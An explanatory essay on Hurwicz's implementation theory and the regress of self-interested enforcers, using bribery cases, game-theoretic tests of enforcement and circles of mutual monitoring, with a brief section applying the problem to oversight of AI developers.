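# Who Enforces the Enforcers: Implementation Theory with Self-Interested Guardians, and Oversight of AI Developers

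## Rules, enforcers and the regress of guardians

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies which rules would lead self-interested people to produce a desired result, such as a sensible choice of power plants or a city of safe buildings. Economists in the field usually assume that someone will enforce the rules. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007, dropped that assumption and treated inspectors, judges and officials as people with interests of their own. The old question of who guards the guardians then becomes the economic question of whether rules can hold when the people who enforce them would also gain by breaking them.

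The New York City fire department's Bureau of Fire Prevention regulates the installation of safety and suppression systems. A restaurant owner waiting for an inspection has a reason to pay the inspector to hurry, and the usual safeguard is a chief who supervises the inspector. But from 2021 to 2023 the head of the bureau, Anthony Saccavino, took bribes to move inspections up the queue, with the help of a second chief, Brian Cordasco. The two received $190,000, as the Associated Press reported in *Ex-FDNY chief gets 3 years in prison for taking bribes* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) credited the FBI and the city's Department of Investigation with the work on the case. Investigators outside the bureau acted this time, but the fire safety rules did not guarantee that they would.

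### The problem one level up

Suppose that a sprinkler system costs a restaurant owner $10,000, and that an inspector will certify the building without one for a $4,000 bribe, so both gain. The city then appoints a supervisor who can expose the inspector. The owner raises the bribe to $7,000, the inspector keeps $4,000 and gives the supervisor $3,000, and the building still has no sprinklers.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In its terms, the owner, the inspector and the supervisor are *players*. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action, for example "sign for $7,000 or more, otherwise refuse". A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player likes the outcome; here it is money. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only his own. The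 bribery above is a Nash equilibrium. If the owner alone turns honest, he spends $10,000 instead of $7,000. If the inspector alone refuses, he loses $4,000. If the supervisor alone makes a report, he gives up $3,000 and his office pays him nothing for it.

Adding a third official above the supervisor changes the price but doesn't solve the problem. A long enough chain of officials would eventually use up the $10,000 there is to share, but each official also draws a salary, and no city will hire ten of them to protect one sprinkler system.

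Economists call the inspector's temptation *moral hazard*. He can misbehave because nobody fully observes what he does; his supervisor sees only a signed certificate. The agreement to split the money is *collusion*, a secret bargain between people whose duty is to check one another. Because the inspector returns every year, the three are in a *repeated game*, in which the same players meet again and can reward or punish each other for past behavior. Repetition can keep an inspector honest if a scandal would cost him years of salary, but it can equally well keep him corrupt, because he loses next year's bribe if he breaks his word to the owner.

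In Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, traffic police supervisors ran the bribery scheme themselves. Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), in *The Real State*, used contacts built over three years to record how the city's traffic police worked in 2015. Station managers told each team of street officers how many drivers to bring in, about 19 vehicles a day on average, and then took bribes from the drivers at the station. The average bribe was about $20 and the average fine about $46, so drivers had reason to settle whether or not they had broken the traffic code. More than half of the recorded accusations concerned things that no third party could verify, such as a dangerous manoeuvre. Bribes made up 78% of the branch's revenue and fines the other 22%. Managers received 63% of the bribe money, and street officers received the rest. The arrangement also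 involved people beyond the managers. Of the drivers brought in, 23% had a high-ranking "protector" they could telephone, and drivers with a protector paid bribes about $9 lower.

In an experiment, the researchers encouraged managers on randomly chosen days to ask for at most half the usual number of drivers. Total bribe income fell, and the street officers did not make up the difference with their own bribes. This is worse than the sprinkler story, in which the supervisor only takes a cut, because in Kinshasa the supervisory layer produced corruption that the officers alone would not have produced. The researchers estimate that the quota also caused 65% of the traffic jams at the intersections where the teams stood. The published version of *The Real State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2024) puts the agency's total revenue at five times its revenue from fines. This evidence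 comes from one part of one force, in a city where the unofficial income of station staff was many times a manager's wage, so the same proportions should not be assumed for a fire department in New York, but it does establish that a layer of supervision can make matters worse.

### Juvenal's question and Glaucon's answer

The classic statement of the difficulty comes from Juvenal, a Roman satirist of the first and second centuries. In *Satire 6*, a long tirade against Roman wives, he reports his friends' advice to lock his wife indoors and asks who will then guard the guards. The wife, he adds, plans ahead and begins with them. In a longer version of the passage, which was found in an Oxford manuscript in 1899 and whose authenticity scholars still dispute, the guards accept a share in the offence in return for their silence. Afterwards "participation seals their lips", because they cannot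 denounce her without denouncing themselves.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) turned the joke into an argument. The wife's guards are first-level guardians. If self-interest makes them unreliable, they need second-level guardians, who are also self-interested and so need a third level, and so on without end. "Since an infinity of guardians is not usually available", he remarked, enforcement would seem to be impossible. Letting one guardian watch several others does not help much, since the capacity for watching is also limited. In this regress of guardians, the chain either ends with someone whom nobody guards or continues without ever reaching a person on whom the rest can rely.

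Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal's view with a much older and more optimistic one from Plato's *Republic*. Socrates says that the guardians of his ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. If Glaucon is right, the regress never starts, because the people at the first level want to do what the rules require.

The remark is only about wine, and Plato trusted guardians less than it suggests. Later in the same book, Socrates compares bad guardians to sheepdogs that turn on the flock like wolves. When Glaucon protests that these guardians have surely had a good education, Socrates declines to affirm it. He wants candidates tested from childhood with hardship, fear and pleasure. Those who pass may own nothing beyond necessities, keep no storehouse that others cannot enter, and touch no gold or silver. Their wage leaves no surplus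 at the end of the year. Plato thus tries to secure good character and also to limit opportunities for wrongdoing, whereas Juvenal's friends suggested only a lock. But the present rulers sort children into future rulers, soldiers and farmers, and if those rulers are corrupt, the selection will be too.

Some officials are honest and some are not, and designers of institutions seldom know in advance which they will get. But they can ask how much honesty a given set of rules requires to work. Economists have a precise way of asking this about the people who live under the rules, but until Hurwicz they rarely asked it about the people who enforce them.

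### What standard implementation theory achieves

The theory grew partly out of a worry about public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone enjoys once it exists. The Lindahl solution was a proposal to charge each person according to how much he values the good. In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that everybody then has a reason to understate his interest and let others pay, and he suspected that any decentralised scheme would fail in the same way. Hurwicz recounts that Samuelson was right on the first point, because telling the truth is not a Nash equilibrium of the Lindahl scheme. On the second he was too pessimistic, at least under the usual assumptions. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard constructed a scheme for three or more people in which each participant names a number within certain limits and the equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody could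 be better off without someone else being worse off.

A scheme of this kind is a *mechanism*, or game form, which specifies what each participant may do and the outcome of every combination of choices. It does not include how participants feel about those outcomes. In an election, the rules and the winner are part of the mechanism, while how each voter feels about the result is part of the payoffs. The distinction matters because a legislator can change the mechanism directly but not people's preferences.

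Maskin (2007), another of that year's laureates, uses a small example in his lecture *Mechanism Design* to show how much a mechanism can do. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they put little weight on the future (state 1) or a lot (state 2).

| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
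|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second choice | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third choice | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Last choice | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state. The authority does not. If it asks them, and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice will always claim state 2, because she prefers gas to oil in either state, and Bob will always claim state 1 for the opposite reason. The authority ends up tossing the coin every time and is wrong half the time. Suppose that it offers them these choices instead:

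| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Top | oil | coal |
| Alice plays Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does. Once he plays Left, Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays Top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Once she plays Bottom, Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he plays Right and the outcome is gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning which state it is in, even though Alice and Bob care nothing for its aims. Economists call this *implementation*, meaning that the mechanism's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the designer wanted.

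Maskin's key condition for whether such designs can implement a goal is monotonicity. Suppose the designer's goal selects oil in one state, and in another state oil has not fallen behind any alternative in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity requires the goal to select oil there too. No mechanism can implement a goal that violates this condition, because if nobody wanted to depart from the choices that led to oil in the first state, nobody has a reason to depart from them in the second, so oil remains an equilibrium outcome. With at least three people, a goal can be implemented if it satisfies both monotonicity and a mild further condition, "no veto power", which requires the goal to accept any outcome that everyone, or everyone except one person, ranks first. Implementation is harder with two people because a mechanism has to punish anyone who departs from the expected choices, and with only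 two it can be hard to tell which of them did.

These strong results about what self-interested people will do inside the rules rest on two assumptions that the table of fuels leaves out. Alice can only play Top or Bottom, and once both players have chosen, the fuel in the table arrives. Yet in state 1 Alice would rather have gas than the oil she is due to get, and she might be able to bribe the clerk who orders the fuel. The table has no row for bribery, and the clerk is not a player, so the theory can't predict whether he would accept. The punishments in the three-person case have the same gap. They are entries in a list of outcomes, and no one in the model has the job of imposing them or a reason to do it.

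Some economists have held that Nash equilibria need no enforcement, since by definition nobody gains by departing from one. Hurwicz rejected this claim because the definition compares a player's choice only with other permitted choices and presupposes some means of delivering the prescribed result. That simplification may be harmless for an auction in a country with reliable courts, but not when the courts themselves are in doubt. Hurwicz wrote that even the most attractive mechanism "remains a utopia" if nobody can carry it out at a bearable cost. His remedy was to include the forbidden moves in the game.

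### AI developers and the available evidence

The companies that build the most capable AI systems pose the same problem with higher stakes. Their leaders decide when to train, test and release a system, and outsiders see little of how they decide, which creates moral hazard. Any party able to stop those leaders has interests too. An auditor may depend on the companies for fees and access, a director may owe his seat to the chief executive, and a government may want the systems for its own army or economy. These interests could make an overseer lax, like the bribed inspector. An overseer that can halt a developer or take over its systems also acquires some of the power that made the developer worth watching, and may become a threat itself, like Plato's sheepdog.

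Evidence on whether enforcers can hold each other to a rule is uneven. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. If honest enforcement is an equilibrium in a plausible model, the regress does not prove enforcement impossible, but the model cannot be used to tell which equilibrium a real police force is in. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give volunteers the power to punish one another, allow bribes, and isolate causes by changing one rule at a time, but the stakes are small and the players will never see each other again. Field studies such as the one in Kinshasa observe working officials and real money, and the best of them also randomise, but what holds in one agency may not hold in the next. For institutions that had to restrain rulers or commanders over generations, the only evidence is historical. The cases are few, many things changed at once, and the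 arrangements that survived get most of the attention. The record of AI oversight directly concerns the bodies in question, but it is short, and much of it comes from companies and overseers with an interest in how it is interpreted.

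## Theory: Hurwicz's legal game inside the true game

In the energy authority's table of fuels, Alice and Bob end up with oil in state 1. Suppose the clerk who places the order will change it to gas for $500, and gas is worth $2,000 more to Alice than oil. She plays Top, pays the clerk, and gains $1,500. Top was her best choice between Top and Bottom, but she does better by also paying the clerk.

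Alice and the clerk can agree to depart from a Nash equilibrium together, and a ban on such agreements is another rule that somebody has to enforce. Hurwicz reported that economists who think Nash equilibria enforce themselves rule out joint departures because Nash's theory concerns "non-cooperative" games, which exclude collusion. That exclusion is an assumption of the model and does not prevent collusion in practice.

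Someone also has to carry out the rules, even if everyone is honest. Hurwicz's example was Social Security, the American public pension system. Legislation can define who should receive a pension and where the money comes from, but an agency still has to check each applicant, calculate the amount and collect the funds before anyone is paid. Hurwicz therefore denied both that Nash equilibria enforce themselves and that they implement themselves.

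### Permitted moves and possible moves

Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, uses chess to explain how Hurwicz fitted rule-breaking into game theory. The legal game contains only the moves that the rules of chess permit. The true game also includes the possibility that a player pockets the opponent's king and damages their own reputation by doing so.

In the legal game, G, each player i has a set Cᵢ of legal strategies and a payoff function Uᵢ, which gives his payoff for every combination of the players' legal strategies. The true game, H, has the same players, but each chooses from a larger set Dᵢ, which contains everything in Cᵢ and every illegal strategy he could carry out. The payoff functions in H also cover the added combinations. As long as everyone follows the rules, G and H give the same payoffs.

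The new payoffs depend on what actually happens after someone breaks a rule. A statute may prescribe prison for an inspector who takes bribes, but in the true game he goes to prison only if somebody discovers the bribe and somebody else prosecutes. Those people are players too, so punishment depends on moves they may or may not make. Refusing to certify a building without sprinklers is in the inspector's Cᵢ, while certifying it is only in his Dᵢ. Similarly, reporting the inspector is a legal strategy for his supervisor, and keeping quiet is an illegal one.

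Illegal moves have changed real institutions, and *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* recounts several cases. In two of them, it reports that Brand and Reed, the speakers of the British and American lower houses, knowingly broke the rules and escaped punishment because majorities supported them. The Roman general Sulla, at odds with the Senate over his war against Mithridates, marched an army into Rome against a long-standing prohibition and exiled, imprisoned or killed thousands of opponents. Each man's expected outcome from breaking the rule depended on how many others would uphold it or support him.

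### Two tests of enforcement

Hurwicz's strong test of successful enforcement requires that, for every illegal strategy, the player has a legal strategy that *dominates* it, meaning that it pays more whatever the other players do. In symbols, for every player i and every illegal strategy dᵢ, there is a legal strategy cᵢ such that

Uᵢ(cᵢ, d₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) for every d₋ᵢ,

where d₋ᵢ stands for any combination of strategies, legal or illegal, that the others might choose. Hurwicz also mentioned a milder version, in which the legal strategy only has to do at least as well.

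Rules that pass the strong test are very robust, since a judge would stay honest even if all his colleagues were corrupt. But Hurwicz thought the test was too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in keeping the rules when everyone else breaks them. He concluded that a somewhat weaker concept would be more reasonable, but he did not define it.

Myerson proposed a definition. His weaker test asks only what a player would do if everyone else kept the rules. For every combination c₋ᵢ of legal strategies by the others, and for every illegal strategy dᵢ, there must be a legal strategy cᵢ such that

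Uᵢ(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, c₋ᵢ).

The legal sets then form a *curb set*, a concept that the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 1991. The name is short for "closed under rational behaviour", meaning that if everyone else stays inside the set, each player's best replies also lie inside it. Myerson used a set of strategies instead of a single equilibrium because, if chess were an equilibrium of the larger game, every move would already be dictated. A curb set can exclude grabbing the king and still leave the players free to choose their openings.

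In a simple example, two officials issue permits in the same office. If both are honest, each earns 3. An official who takes bribes earns 2 whatever his colleague does. An honest official with a corrupt colleague earns 0, perhaps because the colleague blocks his promotion. Each cell of the table lists official A's payoff first, then official B's.

| | B is honest | B takes bribes |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
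| A takes bribes | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Honesty passes the weak test, because an official with an honest colleague earns 3 by staying honest and 2 by taking bribes. It fails the strong test, because an official with a corrupt colleague earns 0 by staying honest and 2 by taking bribes too. For the same reason, mutual bribery is also stable and forms a curb set of its own. Whether the officials keep or break the law therefore depends on what they expect of each other. An official who thinks his colleague is honest with probability p expects 3p from honesty and 2 from bribery, so he stays honest only if p is above two thirds. If a scandal lowered each official's confidence in the other from 90% to 60%, both would turn to bribery even though no rule, wage or penalty had changed.

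The city could try to make honesty pass the strong test by fining bribe-takers 2.5. A bribe-taker would then end up with −0.5, less than the 0 that a lone honest official earns. Honesty passes on paper because this calculation treats the fine as automatic, but somebody has to impose it. If a corrupt colleague will not, the city needs a third official, whose payoffs are not in the table.

Even the weak test is hard to meet for supervisors. Suppose the sprinkler inspector takes no bribes. A supervisor who never opens a file then earns as much as one who checks every file, with less effort. Since Myerson's inequality is strict, the rules fail the test unless the supervisor loses something by not checking, even in a year without bribes, so someone has to monitor whether he checks.

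The formula is also a little more lenient than the original definition of a curb set, which covers players who are unsure which legal strategy the others will use. For example, two inspectors might each start work at the north or south end of town. Each earns 3 if they start at different ends and 0 if they start at the same end, while taking bribes earns 2 for certain. An inspector who knows his colleague's plan does best by following the rules. If he has no idea where his colleague will start, either end earns him 1.5 on average, so he does better by taking bribes. Rules can therefore fail because they leave honest officials uncertain about what their colleagues will do.

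### Ways out of the regress

Hurwicz concluded from what he called "casual empiricism" that people largely follow many rules. The regress of guardians therefore had to end somewhere, and he described several ways it could.

Some enforcement is purely physical. Spikes in parking lots slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. Hurwicz also mentioned that some tribes in Washington State used to leave an offender without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. Such arrangements remove illegal strategies from Dᵢ, or greatly lower their payoff, without requiring a guard to make the right decision at the time. But people still have to install and maintain the spikes, and somebody has to row the offender out and then refuse to fetch him. Physical devices therefore reduce the number of occasions on which an enforcer can fail to enforce the rules, but do not eliminate them.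 Hurwicz considered this perhaps the least important way out.

He put more weight on *intervenors*, his word for individuals or groups who favour the rules and can make lower-level guardians follow them. In the model, an intervenor's preferences must rule out acting illegally himself, and his strategies must include some means of influencing others, such as office, money, charisma or public respect. In the biography *Leonid Hurwicz*, his son Michael also stresses that intervenors need both the power and the willingness to enforce. Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors, while Juvenal's question suggests none are. Hurwicz thought they were rare but real, and he had certain judges in mind.

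An honest clerk with no authority can only refuse his own share of a bribe, so the honest person also has to hold the right post. Hurwicz observed that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among intervenors, which moves the difficulty to whoever does the choosing. The philosopher David Hume recommended the opposite approach. *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan 2000) quotes his advice that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". The maxim is meant for a designer who cannot tell which officials are knaves, and it does not require anyone to believe that all of them are.

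*On the Notion of Social Institutions* (Carmona, 2002) uses a model to show how much can depend on a guardian's character. Two farmers and a guardian live on an island. The weather favours the north and the south in turn, so in each period one farmer has three loaves of bread and the other has none. The guardian produces nothing but is strong enough to impose any division he likes. A farmer's payoff is the square root of the number of loaves he eats. Without sharing, his payoff alternates between about 1.73 and 0, an average of about 0.87. If the guardian makes the lucky farmer share, each farmer eats one loaf in every period, for a payoff of 1, and one loaf is left over for the guardian.

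Everyone gains, but only because Carmona assumes the guardian wants no more than one loaf. Carmona says he made this assumption to make the guardian easier to guard. If the guardian had the farmers' appetite, he would always seize all three loaves, since neither farmer has a move that could stop him.

Elections can stop the regress without any intervenors. If the inspectors and their supervisors are both corrupt but the supervisors hold elective office, citizens who fear for their safety can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to discipline the inspectors. The voters are then third-level guardians, although the inspectors also police them as citizens. Hurwicz thought this required "merely an aroused public", and that the next official, having seen his predecessor lose office, might stay honest out of self-interest.

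His argument assumes free voting, which corrupt officials may be able to prevent if they control the police or the count. It also assumes that voters are informed. A diner cannot tell a genuine fire certificate from one that the owner bought, and he has little reason to investigate when his vote will almost never decide an election. Finally, it assumes that voters want the rule. Hurwicz suggested that Prohibition, the ban on alcohol that the authorities never effectively enforced, may have been a law that could not be implemented in American society. Voters who drank at an illegal bar had little reason to vote out a sheriff who ignored it.

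Ambition, like elections, can motivate officials to enforce the rules. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. The operation advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought it reasonable to explain it by self-interest alone. He did not identify the agency, and one anonymous success cannot show how often ambition has this effect.

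The sprinkler example illustrates how strong the ambition must be. Once the inspector has his $4,000, the owner can offer the supervisor up to $6,000 for his silence before it becomes cheaper to install the sprinklers. The supervisor will report the fraud if he expects this to earn him a promotion worth $7,000, but he will take the money if the promotion is worth only $5,000. The promotion also has to come from someone who wants the fraud exposed, which is unlikely if the people who decide on promotions receive a share of the bribes.

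### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz's last solution arranges the guardians in a circle instead of a chain. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three people are therefore enough for every guard to be watched. However, Hurwicz claims only that the circle works if watching produces honest behaviour.

In an invented example, each of the three guards earns a wage of 10 and can gain 2 by neglecting his duty. If the guard responsible for him is watching, that guard detects the neglect with probability 0.3, and the offender loses his wage. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so a guard does better by watching. But if the guard responsible for him is also neglecting his duty, the expected loss is zero, and he does better by neglecting his own. The circle therefore passes the weak test, because it is an equilibrium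 for all three to watch, but fails the strong one, because it is also an equilibrium for all three to neglect their duty.

The circle works only if the detection probability is above 0.2. At 0.15 the expected loss is only 1.5, and each guard neglects his duty even if the other two are diligent. A larger circle would not help, because each guard would still have only one watcher, who catches him 15% of the time.

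The two officials both earn more when both are honest, but the guards all earn more when all are negligent. Three diligent guards earn 10 each, while three negligent ones earn 12 each at the expense of the treasure's owner. One bribe could be enough to make all three negligent. Suppose guard 1 pays guard 2 1.5 to stop watching him. Guard 2 receives 1.5, gains 2 from his own neglect and risks an expected loss of 3, so he comes out 0.5 ahead. Guard 1 gains 2 from neglect and pays 1.5, so he is also 0.5 ahead. Nobody is watching guard 3 any longer, so he stops too, and then guard 2 no longer runs any risk. Neither test of enforcement would reveal this danger, because both measure only what one player gains by changing his strategy alone.

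Hurwicz noted that any guard in the circle can also be an intervenor. With these numbers, one intervenor is enough to rule out general neglect. If guard 3 watches guard 2 regardless of his own payoff, guard 2 would gain 2 from neglect but lose an expected 3, so he watches guard 1. Guard 1 is then in the same position and watches guard 3. The bribe of 1.5 would still tempt guard 2, so one intervenor keeps the other guards diligent only as long as they do not make deals with each other.

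The example also assumes that a guard loses his wage when another guard catches him, but someone has to decide whether the accusation is true and then stop the pay. Myerson saw a related difficulty in Hurwicz's circle of guards. To judge whether guard 2 is doing his job, guard 3 also needs to know something about guard 1, so each guard's task keeps growing. Myerson concluded that some of the judging must be collective, with the members of a ruling group together hearing the evidence against any one of them.

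*Beyond Hurwicz* (2026), a recent preprint, claims more generally that circular mechanisms are unstable and that designers stabilise them with enforcement costs that do not respond to strategic play. The fixed detection probability of 0.3 sets a cost of this kind, and the bribe to guard 2 shows what happens when a guard can reduce that probability to zero. The preprint also argues that a narrow class of designs can do without such fixed costs by making anyone who tries to shift the equilibrium pay before he knows whether he will succeed. This would deter guard 1 only if he could not evade the payment, and the requirement to pay is another rule that has to be enforced.

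### What Hurwicz left unfinished

Hurwicz began studying the guardians after years of trying to define an institution. In 1993 he published a chapter, *Implementation and enforcement*, in a volume on political economy. In *Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (1996), he treated an institution as a family of mechanisms. A minimum-wage law, for example, fixes one feature of the labour market but is compatible with many ways of hiring and bargaining. Carmona quotes the 1996 paper's point that a mechanism's results "must also be 'delivered'", which takes communication and the physical movement of goods and money as well as enforcement. Hurwicz called all these activities together "genuine implementation". In his Nobel lecture he used the term to mean having the money and information to run an institution and the legislation to authorise it, and he conceded that this would need a more elaborate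 model than the one he was using.

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* first appeared as a University of Minnesota paper in 1998. In Myerson's account, that version already contained the legal game inside the true game, the strong test and the circle of mutual monitoring. Hurwicz added the doubt about the strong test when he revised the paper for his Nobel lecture. He worked on the paper from the mid-1990s until 2007, according to *Leonid Hurwicz*, and still left the weaker test to others in the published lecture. *Part front matter for Part II Mechanisms and Institutions* (2022), from his collected papers, calls his work on institutions an "unfinished attempt" that occupied the last twenty years of his life.

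The theory left unsettled where the rules come from. Carmona, whose dissertation committee included Hurwicz, wanted to describe everything as one endlessly repeated game in which inspectors and judges are ordinary players and an institution is a family of strategies. Hurwicz did not accept that this was general enough to include mechanism design. Carmona records his view that institutions in a repeated game grow out of the play itself, while in mechanism design they come from outside, or from an earlier game among other people. If they come from outside or from an earlier game, a designer can set up a circle of guards, but the theory still has to explain what the designer wants and who enforces his choice of guards.

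Samuelson suspected that no decentralised scheme could provide public goods. Groves and Ledyard showed otherwise for players who stay within the rules. Hurwicz thought that allowing illegal strategies also reopened the question, and that the answer might depend on how one defines decentralisation.

In practice, nobody can write down the true game of a real country. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, use the drafting of the United States Constitution as their example. The delegates knew that relying on voluntary contributions from the states had crippled the previous central authority and that an army would need taxes, but many of them feared a powerful government after British rule. Much of their debate was about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce, rather than which were best. They could not list every action open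 to the future players or agree on the equilibria. Both tests of enforcement begin with a complete list of illegal strategies, so a designer who overlooks one may approve rules that officials will break once they discover it. Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that people writing a constitution could realistically solve this problem by assigning probabilities to the unknown possibilities.

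## Theory: why enforcers act on a law when others expect them to

Hurwicz's true game contains every move that people can make, legal or not. After a city council passes a fire safety law, owners can still leave out the sprinklers, inspectors can still sign false certificates, and judges can still jail or release anyone. Since the law doesn't change which moves are possible, it is puzzling that anyone, especially an enforcer, would act differently after it passes.

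### Words on paper

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. In the standard payoff table, both do worse if both confess than if neither does, because they spend longer in jail. The usual explanation, that the law prescribes a longer sentence, assumes that the judge and the jailer will enforce the law, but the table leaves out their choices.

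Mailath and colleagues imagine a single "Game of Life" whose players are all people, present and future. The players' strategies cover everything they could physically do in any situation. Physics alone determines the outcome, so if enough strong people try to lock a man up, he ends up in a cell. Buying weapons or recruiting allies doesn't change the game, because these are moves within it.

Whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium depends on what the players can do, what their actions cause, what they know and what they want. A new law does not change what people can do or what their actions physically cause. If it also does not change what they know or want, the Game of Life has the same Nash equilibria as before.

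Suppose a statute requires everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. People pay because officials take defaulters to court, judges sentence them and jailers lock them up. A judge or jailer who refused would lose his job or go to jail himself. If the statute were deleted but everyone behaved as before, their behaviour would still be an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by changing his own conduct alone. It could also be an equilibrium for nobody to pay or collect the tax while the statute is in force.

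On this view a law is *cheap talk*, a message that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and compels nobody. It matters because it shapes what people expect of each other, which helps them settle on one of several equilibria. An inspector who expects his supervisor, the courts and the public to act on the fire code has reason to act on it too.

Mailath and colleagues support the argument with American cases. In Connecticut, merchants openly sold contraceptives for years despite a statute against them, and officials did nothing. In California, people kept applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory and ended that law's force. For much of the last century, in a large part of the country, a Black man who talked back to a white man risked being lynched. An outsider would have concluded that talking back was a capital offence, although the killers were guilty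 of murder under the written law. A policeman who arrested them would probably have faced a jury that refused to convict.

In their other example, the government imprisoned American-born citizens of Japanese descent during the Second World War and took their property. The Constitution guaranteed due process, yet every court up to the Supreme Court behaved as if the guarantee had an exception. This case is less clear than they suggest, because President Roosevelt had authorised the policy in a written order, so officials were choosing between two texts. The cases show that enforcement can differ from written law, but not how often it does.

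Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, made a similar argument in a 2000 book, which Mailath and colleagues discovered after finishing their first version in 1998. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, an extract from a later book, Basu asks why "ink on paper" should make drivers slow down and make a traffic warden chase those who do not. He complains that economists who study law have mostly avoided the question. ThePrint published his application of the point to India, where many well-drafted laws have no effect because the police and magistrates ignore violations.

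Basu's lecture slides present the argument as a small game. Two citizens each choose between A, which helps the other citizen, and B, which gives whoever plays it a higher payoff. A third player, the enforcer, chooses whether to fine those who play B. Each cell lists the payoffs of the first citizen, the second citizen and the enforcer.

| | Enforcer does not fine | Enforcer fines |
|---|---|---|
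| Both citizens play A | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the first plays B | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Only the second plays B | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both citizens play B | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the citizens expect fines, both play A, and the enforcer does better by standing ready to fine. If they expect no fines, both play B, and the enforcer does better by leaving them alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The payoffs in the table don't depend on any statute, so a statute against B can change behavior only by leading all three people to expect the first outcome.

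The good equilibrium in this table is fragile because it requires the enforcer to choose at the same time as the citizens. If he could see their choices first, a single offence would make him prefer not to fine, since he would get 2 by not fining and 1 by fining. Citizens who knew this would both play B. Shared expectations can therefore lead an enforcer to patrol, but he needs a further incentive to punish someone who has already broken the law.

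### When a law changes what people want or know

One objection is that laws affect what people want. Someone who would happily take a neighbour's bicycle may feel guilty once theft is a crime, or fear that God will punish him for it. Mailath and colleagues accept that this is "undoubtedly correct to some extent", and they call such conditioning one of the foundations of civilised societies. But they study the traditional case, in which people care only about physical outcomes, and the invariance result depends on that assumption. If enough of the judges whom Hurwicz called intervenors care about the law for its own sake, a new law can create an equilibrium that did not exist before.

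A law can also convey information, and Mailath and colleagues address this more fully. In their example, speeding saves a driver 1 unit of inconvenience but carries an expected penalty of 2*x*, where *x* is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The penalty rises with *x* because a speeding driver is easier to catch when few others speed. A driver gains from speeding if fewer than half of the others obey, so everyone obeying and everyone speeding are both equilibria.

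Now suppose that some drivers are reckless and value speed so highly that they always speed. They make up one third of drivers in a good state of the world and two thirds in a bad one, and the good state has a probability of one quarter. A prudent driver's own prudence is mild evidence of the good state, so he raises its probability to two fifths. Even if every prudent driver obeyed, he would expect only 7/15 of drivers to obey, which is just under half, so everyone speeds.

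Suppose a court knows the true state and announces a speed limit only in the good one. Prudent drivers then learn from the announcement that two thirds of drivers are prudent, and they obey even though no penalty has changed.

This gives the court a reputation that it could misuse. Suppose safety is worth 6*x* to each driver. If the court announced a limit in the bad state, prudent drivers would each get 2 by obeying, compared with 1 when everyone speeds, so a court that cared about them would be tempted to announce one. But everyone would see that most drivers had ignored the limit, and nobody would obey the court again. The court would gain 1 now and lose 3 in every later period with a good state, which is one period in four. It therefore won't announce a limit in the bad state if it gives the next period at least 4/7 of the weight of the present one. Mailath and colleagues put this threshold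 at two thirds because they count general speeding as 0 where their own formula gives 1, but their conclusion still holds after the correction.

They suggest that real courts reason in the same way. If the Supreme Court had declared the wartime internment unconstitutional, the government might have ignored the ruling, and the court would have lost authority. They offer no direct evidence of the judges' motives. But if they are right, a court that depends on others to carry out its rulings has a reason to avoid confronting a government just when confrontation is most needed.

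### Focal points and authority

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that when a game has several equilibria, anything that draws the players' attention to one of them can lead everyone to expect it and so play it. He called such an equilibrium a *focal point*. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson applies the idea to a game between rival claimants and argues that political institutions depend on the same kind of equilibrium selection in a more fundamental game.

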